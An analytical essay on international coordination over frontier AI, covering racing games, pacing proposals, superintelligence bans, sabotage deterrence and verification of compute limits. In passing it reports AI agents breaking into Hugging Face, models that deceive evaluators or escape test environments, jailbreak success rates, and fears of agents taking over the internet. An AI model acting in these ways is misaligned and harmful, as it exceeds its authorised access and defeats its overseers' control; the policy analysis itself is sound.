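When harm spreads like this, the least careful developer largely determines the risk for everyone. Suppose five developers in different countries each build a system that could cause a worldwide disaster. Four of them each have a 1% chance of causing one, and the fifth, which is careless, has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8, or about 23%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, the total falls only to about 22%. If the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to about 14%. A country with a careful developer would therefore gain most from a rule that restrains the careless one, but it has no power to make rules for a developer in another country.

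Developers differ in how well they protect their models. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, cites US government tests of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. The US government has an interest in finding Chinese models less safe, and the model dates from 2025. American developers can be careless too, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI.

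A state can still do much alone. It can repair its software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile respirators, as supporters of resilience recommend. The case for acting together is strongest for harms that these defences would not contain.

### A game between two states

Game theory helps explain why states with a common interest in safety might still fail to act on it. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to take care with frontier AI or to race. Each cell below shows A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

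| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both took care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to take care doesn't solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

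Now suppose the racer shares the danger it creates, which cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If B takes care, A now does best by taking care too, so neither state has a reason to depart from mutual care. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that takes care alone still gets 0. Each state therefore needs assurance that the other will take care. If A thinks B will take care with probability p, A expects 3p from taking care and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so taking care is better when p is above one half.

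That assurance doesn't require trust. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would make each side confident the other was also constrained.

Which game the states are in depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Let 4 be what a lone racer gets if nothing goes wrong, and suppose racing has a probability r of causing a catastrophe that the racer values at −K. Its expected payoff is then 4(1 − r) − rK. This is less than 3, the payoff from mutual care, when

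K > (1 − 4r)/r.

At r = 0.15, K has to exceed only about 2.7, which is less than the value of winning alone. It has to exceed 16 at r = 0.05 and 96 at r = 0.01. Two governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can still face different games if one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 1%.

In the original game, with its payoff of 4, a penalty can deter a state from racing alone, as shared danger does in the second game. Suppose the other states detect a violation with probability d and impose a penalty F. A lone racer expects 4 − dF, which is less than 3 if dF is greater than 1. A penalty of 5 would be enough if they caught more than one violation in five, while a penalty of 2 would require them to catch more than half. If an outside body punishes every violator, taking care becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. If only the injured state punishes, nobody punishes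 two states that cheat at the same time, so mutual racing remains stable.

States that face each other repeatedly can also punish cheating by ending their cooperation. If they decide each year whether to cooperate, and never do so again after a violation, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. The threat fails if a year of cheating wins the race outright, or if the state can hide its cheating for long enough.

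### What competition does to safety effort

The two-state game treats safety as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose how much safety to give up. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

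Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the benefit is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, and since each team wins with probability 1/n, that cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives

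s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that expression is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gains less.

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Everyone's capability is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
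| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

These results follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. They suggest that reducing hostility could matter as much as reducing the number of competitors. Another, surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it has a reason to cut safety.

That seems to count against the openness that most plans for cooperation require, but the teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it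 is high, each slows down to avoid the disaster, even without a treaty. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible. Hiding new models makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Information therefore helps if the parties can use it to respond to a violation. Fudenberg and Koh studied companies, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

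### Which game governments think they are playing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every economically relevant task. They find four situations:

- Both states pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat.
- Both race because they fear defeat more.
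- Each would pause if it could be sure of the other, as in the assurance game.
- The leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

A pause is harder to sustain if the winner takes everything, or if both sides are certain that superintelligence is possible. American leaders often talk as though the winner would take everything. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that many US policymakers and think tanks describe the competition as zero-sum. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's appeal for pacing an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an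 American monopoly. A government that sees the competition this way will treat an offer of mutual restraint as an attempt to gain an advantage.

Several researchers whom Roussel and colleagues cite think instead that the two countries are already in the assurance game, because a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. Roussel and colleagues are more cautious, finding little room for a pause now but expecting more as people grow more afraid of losing control. They rely mostly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of the views of the few leaders who would decide. Two of the team's seven members work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

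### What cooperation would be for

People who want states to act together have four different aims, and an agreement that satisfied one group might look useless or dangerous to another.

| Aim | What it would restrict | What it needs from rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety standards | How developers test and protect models | Agreement on methods |
| Coordinated pacing | How fast capabilities improve | Agreement on a limit, and proof that others keep it |
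| Prohibition | The development of superintelligence | Agreement by every state able to build it, or pressure on those that refuse |
| Deterrence by sabotage | One state's attempt to dominate through AI | No treaty, but clear communication |

Agreeing on common safety standards is the least demanding aim for governments because it doesn't limit the speed of development. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* compares it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but follow shared safety standards. American and Chinese experts would discuss how to test for dangerous abilities without sharing the most effective attacks or the biological details. They could also compare the filters that developers put around a model, but they would not discuss the model's inner workings, since that knowledge might help a rival build a better one.

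The article's main precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and moved its rules closer to those of Europe and North America. The case shows that China will sometimes adopt international safety norms. But this was an easy concession, because gene-edited babies offered China no military advantage.

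Standards would reduce the risk from the careless developer in the earlier example, but they might not be enough if models improved faster than the tests for them.

**Coordinated pacing.** In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about pacing AI development so that safety research has time to catch up. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A government could develop this ability to slow research without yet deciding to use it.

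Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing AI development. In January he had thought a slowdown impossible because authoritarian states would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

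Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

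*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a much longer delay, postponing superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Under its plan, companies would disclose almost everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

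Slowing down would also delay benefits. Amodei cites his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year slowdown delayed treatments that would save 2 million lives a year. The slowdown would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of a disaster killing a billion people by more than 0.2 percentage points. As with a review before release, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the disaster is. A delay until 2040 could postpone many more cures.

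Critics worry more about cheating. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls restraint by one country "unilateral disarmament" and argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that others would punish an attacker. This is a good objection to a freeze in the United States alone, such as the one proposed in the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw new AI computing capacity. It applies less to a mutual limit on future models, which would leave defenders with the tools they have. A mutual limit would still fail if dF were too small, and d depends on how well each side can check the other.

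Amodei tries to protect against cheating by keeping China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine pacing with restrictions on chip exports and measures against the theft and copying of American models. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI. The New Indian Express objects that this approach prepares for a follower that keeps racing, whereas the remedy in Roussel and colleagues' model is for the follower to fear catastrophe more. The objection probably goes too far, since a follower with less chance of overtaking also has less reason to race. But chip controls make it easier for China to believe that pacing is meant to keep it in second place.

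The worry about regulatory capture applies to pacing too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a reason for governments to set the limits, as they would under Amodei's proposed legislation.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think extra time may not be enough. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that nobody knows how to keep control of systems much more intelligent than people. Even if one developer solved the problem, another could go ahead without the solution. In an October 2025 statement whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus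 on safety and strong public support.

Miotti wants members of an agreement to ban superintelligence at home and to use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tries to build it. He believes they could detect an attempt because advanced chips come from very few suppliers and the data centres use as much power as small cities. He also wants governments to act soon, because better algorithms may one day make such large data centres unnecessary.

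The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has cited the race with China to argue against a moratorium by one country. Miotti's plan is international, so the dispute is about whether a treaty can hold. The Free Beacon points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with five recognised nuclear powers. Four more countries have since acquired the bomb, and the Free Beacon mostly credits American military protection for the restraint of the others. Miotti answers that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

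Neither fact settles the matter. Three of the four newcomers never joined the treaty, so their bombs reflect its limited membership more than cheating by its members. Fear of retaliation may also have done more than any treaty to prevent nuclear war. The standard would have to be higher for AI, because the world has survived nine nuclear states, but a single superintelligence could be fatal if Miotti is right about loss of control.

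**Deterrence by sabotage.** Some strategists doubt that rivals will agree to anything important. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to prevent one another from gaining dominance by threatening each other's AI projects. A state that built a superintelligent system could lose control of it, which would endanger every state, or keep control and might then dominate the others. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project by corrupting a training run, attacking the data centre over a network or, as a last resort, bombing it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI powers.

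In the two-state game, sabotage supplies the penalty F, and espionage supplies the chance of detection d. No court or treaty is needed. But spies make mistakes. If f is the chance that a rival wrongly attacks a state that has taken care, that state expects 3 − fF, and taking care is better than racing only if

(d − f)F > 1.

With F = 4 and d = 0.5, deterrence works if f is 0.1 (the left side is 1.6). It fails if f is 0.3 (the left side is 0.8), because a state that expects to be attacked anyway has little reason to hold back.

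Mistakes are more likely with threats of sabotage than with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, when the project's purpose may still be unclear. A government also might not carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with until 1964. Bombing a data centre in a country that does have nuclear weapons would be much riskier.

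Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that deterrence needs care, and they want states to explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them. Those steps need some cooperation, so deterrence may work better to support an agreement than to replace one. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also considered how threats against data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

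### Objections to a global authority

Standards, pacing and prohibition all raise the question of who would be in charge. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Such refusals reflect a concern about sovereignty. Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but not foreign inspectors or the officials of a world body.

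An international agreement limits what a state may do at home but gives it some control over what others do to it, which matters most to countries without frontier developers. Australia, for example, already bears the consequences of decisions made in California and has no vote on them. In the same week as Trump's speech, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Such an agreement is less attractive to the United States, which would have to accept limits on the world's leading AI industry in return for protection against weaker competitors.

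A related fear is that a body strong enough to restrain every developer could itself become a danger. If it held the only advanced AI, whoever took control of it might gain the permanent dominance that the agreement was supposed to prevent. This is a serious objection to giving one organisation a monopoly on development, but a weaker one to a body that may inspect and report without building models or controlling troops. The AI Futures Project's plan is meant to avoid the problem by having several companies in several countries develop AI slowly, under mutual observation.

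Others accept international cooperation but not a central institution. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Sam Altman and others have proposed, would be premature because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for one organisation to understand. They prefer the existing mixture of safety institutes, standards bodies, treaties and groups of like-minded states, because if one fails, others can carry on, and several attempts at the same problem show which approach works. Their example is the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on technical standards from loosely connected organisations.

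Networks suit the assurance game well because, if states already prefer mutual care, regular contact among their experts can give each of them confidence in the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, states also need a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, and a loose network has no obvious way to impose one. The internet's engineers rarely faced this problem because a computer that didn't follow the common standards failed to connect, whereas a developer that ignores a common safety standard may get a better model sooner. Kerry and colleagues still see a need for the great powers, and expect no broad consensus on the military use of AI unless the United States and China first agree with each other.

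## What an agreement would have to define and verify

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which neither rival can tell whether the other will keep an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) observes that whether AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on verification, the means by which parties check on one another. Negotiators therefore have to choose limits that reduce the danger and that outsiders can observe.

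### What to limit

Training compute is the easiest candidate, because it depends on chips that inspectors can count.

A limit on capabilities, of the kind that if-then commitments use, would address the danger more directly than a limit on compute. But the parties would have to agree on a test and then make sure that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use compute as a stand-in because they think researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for a better rule. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cautions that even if inspectors could prove that a model stayed under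 a compute limit or a test score, somebody would still have to show that the rule prevented the harm.

States could instead limit what people do with AI. In domestic debates, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models want to put the burden on developers and leave users free. The Carnegie Endowment notes that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models. Between rival states, rules on uses are also harder to check, because the same model on the same chips can be used by a hospital or an army.

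A newer idea is to limit the automation of AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments specify how much automation would probably pose severe risks. Companies that passed this threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing automation in this way would outweigh the downsides. Such a limit would be hard to verify, because a data centre running automated experiments looks much like any other from outside.

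### A moderate and a strict agreement

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is a moderate example. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Development could continue unless the network found a project's risks unacceptable and paused it.

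The same paper reviews proposals with a second, higher threshold, above which only an international laboratory could develop models. One sets it at 10²³ operations, and another, by Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets it at 10²⁴. A third uses a "tolerable" level of risk instead of a number.

MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could still use existing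 models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades.

Verifying the moderate treaty depends mainly on good audits of a few large developers, while verifying the strict one depends on knowing where nearly all the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the strict treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

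### How many chips a limit allows

In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost about $900 million. If each one draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 30,000 American homes. It is hard to buy that much equipment and electricity without suppliers and the power company noticing.

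| Training compute | Where the number appears | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | State frontier laws; FRONTIER Act | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, prohibition | 290 | 400 kW |
| 10²² | MIRI draft, monitoring | 3 | 4 kW |

The chips needed for a training run at MIRI's prohibition threshold would fit in a modest server room. The 16-chip cap partly compensates for this, because 16 chips would need about five years to reach that threshold, though they would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days.

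These numbers also change with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 13 in seven years, which is below the cap. Negotiators could keep the threshold fixed, which would allow more capable models each year. Or they could lower it each year, which would mean monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips and eventually having to consider home computers.

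Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The main practical argument for MIRI's limits on research is that a compute threshold would remain effective if algorithms stopped improving. Those limits would be the most controversial part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

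Electricity would be a cruder limit. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build. Large sites are visible from space, so violations would be easy to see. But on the figures above, one gigawatt runs about 700,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in four days. A cap on construction would slow the growth of computing power without preventing large training runs in existing centres.

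### What each side declares

Verification starts with declarations. Baker and colleagues divide it into checking declared activity and looking for undeclared activity. For declared activity, inspectors have to confirm that a developer produced its models as it claims and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared activity, they have to confirm that known data centres have no large amount of unexplained computing time and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

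A declaration could list data centres, the chips in each, and every training run above the threshold. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that national regulators collect reports on data-centre use and approve frontier models in advance, and that an international agency monitor the national systems.

Declaring automated research is harder because it has no standard unit. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a domestic version in which developers would send the US government confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research and how well people still supervised it. They would also report any material change within four business days. Rival governments would probably want to exchange less detail, but a report of a sudden change could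 give them time to consult.

China already collects some of the information a declaration would contain. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 mentions models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves, but it is only guidance. Amodei has proposed that companies give an independent evaluator continuing access during training. Neither China nor the United States requires this, so a treaty that did would need new law in both countries.

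### How inspectors check

| Method | Input | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Factory and sales records, serial numbers | Who holds which chips, and where | Smuggled and older chips are missing |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Images, heat, electricity use | Location of large data centres | Small or disguised sites escape notice |
| Data-centre inspection | Access to the building, cameras, seals | A confirmed count of chips | Inspectors visit only sites they know about |
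| Workload records | Logs, code, saved copies of models | What the chips computed | Operators falsify logs |
| Network taps and sensors | Traffic between chips, power readings | Mismatches with the declared work | Operators tamper with the devices |
| On-chip mechanisms | Signed messages from the chip | Its rough location or activity | Attackers extract the signing key |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff testimony | Evidence of hidden work | Staff are loyal or afraid |

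Officials would register each chip as it left one of the few factories that make them, and track it from then on. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because several small sites can train a model together. Chips that companies have already bought would be the hardest to register. If the world held 10 million such chips and 1% were left off the register, those 100,000 chips could carry out three training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time. Scher and colleagues therefore want police and intelligence agencies to trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use and surprise inspections.

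Satellite images can help find a gigawatt site, and probably a 40-megawatt one, but they are of little use for finding a 400-kilowatt server room in an office block. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Continuations compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras, seals and visits to nuclear sites. The comparison is good for counting chips but weaker for monitoring their use, because chips that train a prohibited model can also run a permitted chatbot. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

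**Records of computing workloads.** With "compute accounting", a data centre records its work to show that too little chip time is left over for a violation. A centre with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days available in 100 days. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a prohibited run would take up 58% of them, so inspectors would have to account for just over 42% to rule it out. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, the run would take up 0.6%, and they would have to account for more than 99.4%. Unexplained time also adds up across centres, so ten centres of this size, each with 6% of its time unexplained, could together hide a run of 10²⁶ operations.

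Inspectors could check the records by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If 10% of the record is false, 20 checks have an 88% chance of hitting at least one false part. If only 1% is false, the chance is 18%, and inspectors would need about 210 checks to reach 88%. They must also be able to recognise a false record when they rerun it. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

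Network taps would copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work, while power meters would give a separate estimate of how much computing was done. Both could be added to some existing hardware, but neither is ready to withstand a determined government's attempts to evade it.

**Limits on the links between chips.** A cheaper method is to make large training runs impractical rather than try to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A model with 100 billion parameters that sends 2 bytes per parameter after every training step would send 200 gigabytes each time. Over a link of 10 megabytes a second, each exchange would take five and a half hours, and 10,000 steps would take more than six years. A chatbot on the same chips might need less than one megabyte a second for its text.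 Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code.

The method is less effective when the limit is lower. One group of 128 chips, working alone, would need 62 years to complete 10²⁶ operations, but only about seven and a half months to complete 10²⁴. New training techniques that send much less data would also make the method less effective.

**On-chip mechanisms.** Timing a chip's replies to servers around the world could show roughly where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from somewhere else. More advanced mechanisms would log what the chip computed. These could leave the smallest margin of error of any method, according to Baker and colleagues, but the verifying state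 would have to trust the chip's suppliers, and some existing chips might need replacing.

One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Later estimates are longer, at "several years".

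Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soonest because they need little technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Even fewer can lead it. *Article IX*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on MIRI's draft, cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model.

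If 150 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would reveal it that year would be 78%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A government could lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. A secret project would need fewer people if AI systems took over most of the research.

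Baker and colleagues found that staff-based methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical methods without much more engineering work to strengthen them. They call for funding, pilot programmes and attempts by friendly experts to defeat each method. This work was still to be done in August 2026, when IFP recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. The methods need not catch every violation if the penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

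### Protecting secrets

An inspector with full access to an AI system could steal sensitive information, including the model's weights. A state might refuse inspections for this reason, even if it were complying with the agreement.

Inspectors can reduce the problem by asking for less information, since a chip count or a check on link speeds reveals little about the models. When they need to examine a model, they could use a secure area inside a chip that runs only software both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. They might, for instance, confirm that a model had passed a test without seeing its weights. Nvidia's chips already have a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could resist a well-resourced state. Inspectors could also use a small computing centre that both sides guard together. A more speculative option is an AI system that both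 sides trust, which would examine the evidence and report only whether a violation had occurred.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate information and power, so they would apply it only to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They also want several parties to approve any use of a verification device to shut chips down. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 290 chips running for 100 days, well below the scale that Baker and colleagues' RAND paper covers. An agreement that strict would therefore require more intrusive checks than those in the RAND paper, the most detailed study so far.

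### Hard cases

Open-weight models cannot be recalled once they are released. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit in MIRI's draft, but the draft restricts only new training, so anyone could still run them. That is reasonable as long as the released models are safe enough, but an agreement signed after the release of a dangerous open model would also have to control who ran it. Retraining an open model is also easy to hide, because adjusting one with 10²¹ operations would take 16 chips about two days.

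Developers can also improve a model after its main training by connecting it to other software or letting it spend longer on each problem, as OpenAI did with o1. A limit on training compute does not count the operations a model uses while it works, so a model under the limit may later do things that nobody expected. To control this, inspectors would have to know about every copy in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside secure, monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues prefer to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, partly because controls on its use would be more invasive.

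Small sites matter because computing can be spread across them. Six data centres with 5,000 chips each could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days if they could work together efficiently, and each would draw only about 7 megawatts. MIRI's cap has the same problem. Eighteen groups of 16 chips, worth about $9 million in all, could reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, and each group would be small enough to escape monitoring. Linking the groups over the ordinary internet is inefficient today, but the cap becomes less safe as methods for doing so improve.

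Military projects may be the hardest case, because exempting them would let a government move a prohibited project to an army base, while including them would lead foreign inspectors to ask to enter classified sites. A possible compromise is to use only the least intrusive methods, such as counting the chips at a military data centre and checking the links between them without reading any code. Inspectors could not do this at a base that the government had kept secret. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear as governments realise what superintelligence would mean for the balance of power. A chip register would therefore be more reliable if states started it before then.

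### Showing self-limitation without an agreement

A state may also want to reassure its rivals before any treaty exists. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that the United States develops AI powerful enough to overcome every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. They are unsure whether this is technically possible, but if China or Russia believed it was about to happen, either might attack first. Patell and Guest define "restraint" as a commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This commitment would not require the United States to slow its AI development.

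A promise is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a state planning to dominate others would make the same promise. Even a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may not help. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 10 to a peaceful state. An aggressive state gains the same 10, plus 50 from dominating its rivals later. The peaceful state would give up as much as 10 to prevent the war, but the aggressive one would give up as much as 60. The aggressive state would therefore match any sacrifice the peaceful one was willing to make, and rivals could not tell the two apart.

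A commitment is more convincing if a country would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A president could make a public pledge and risk the country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. They see more potential in putting assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its word and recover otherwise. Very few precedents exist, and the loss of the assets and the damage to the country's reputation would together have to outweigh the value of world dominance.

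Rivals would be most fully reassured if the threat were impossible, for example because AI systems refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove such training. Rivals would also have to be sure that no system without these refusals existed, so the problem of hidden data centres would remain. A model that could not design weapons might still help to build a successor that could, or make scientific discoveries with military uses.

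Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change. A new president may not share the aims of the one who made the promise, and a government may become more aggressive as its power grows. They recommend regular diplomacy partly because repeated contact gives rivals fresh evidence. A government that said it was pacing its own developers would face a similar problem. If it opened a data centre to foreign experts, they would learn how many chips the centre held that day, but not what was happening elsewhere or what the next government would do.

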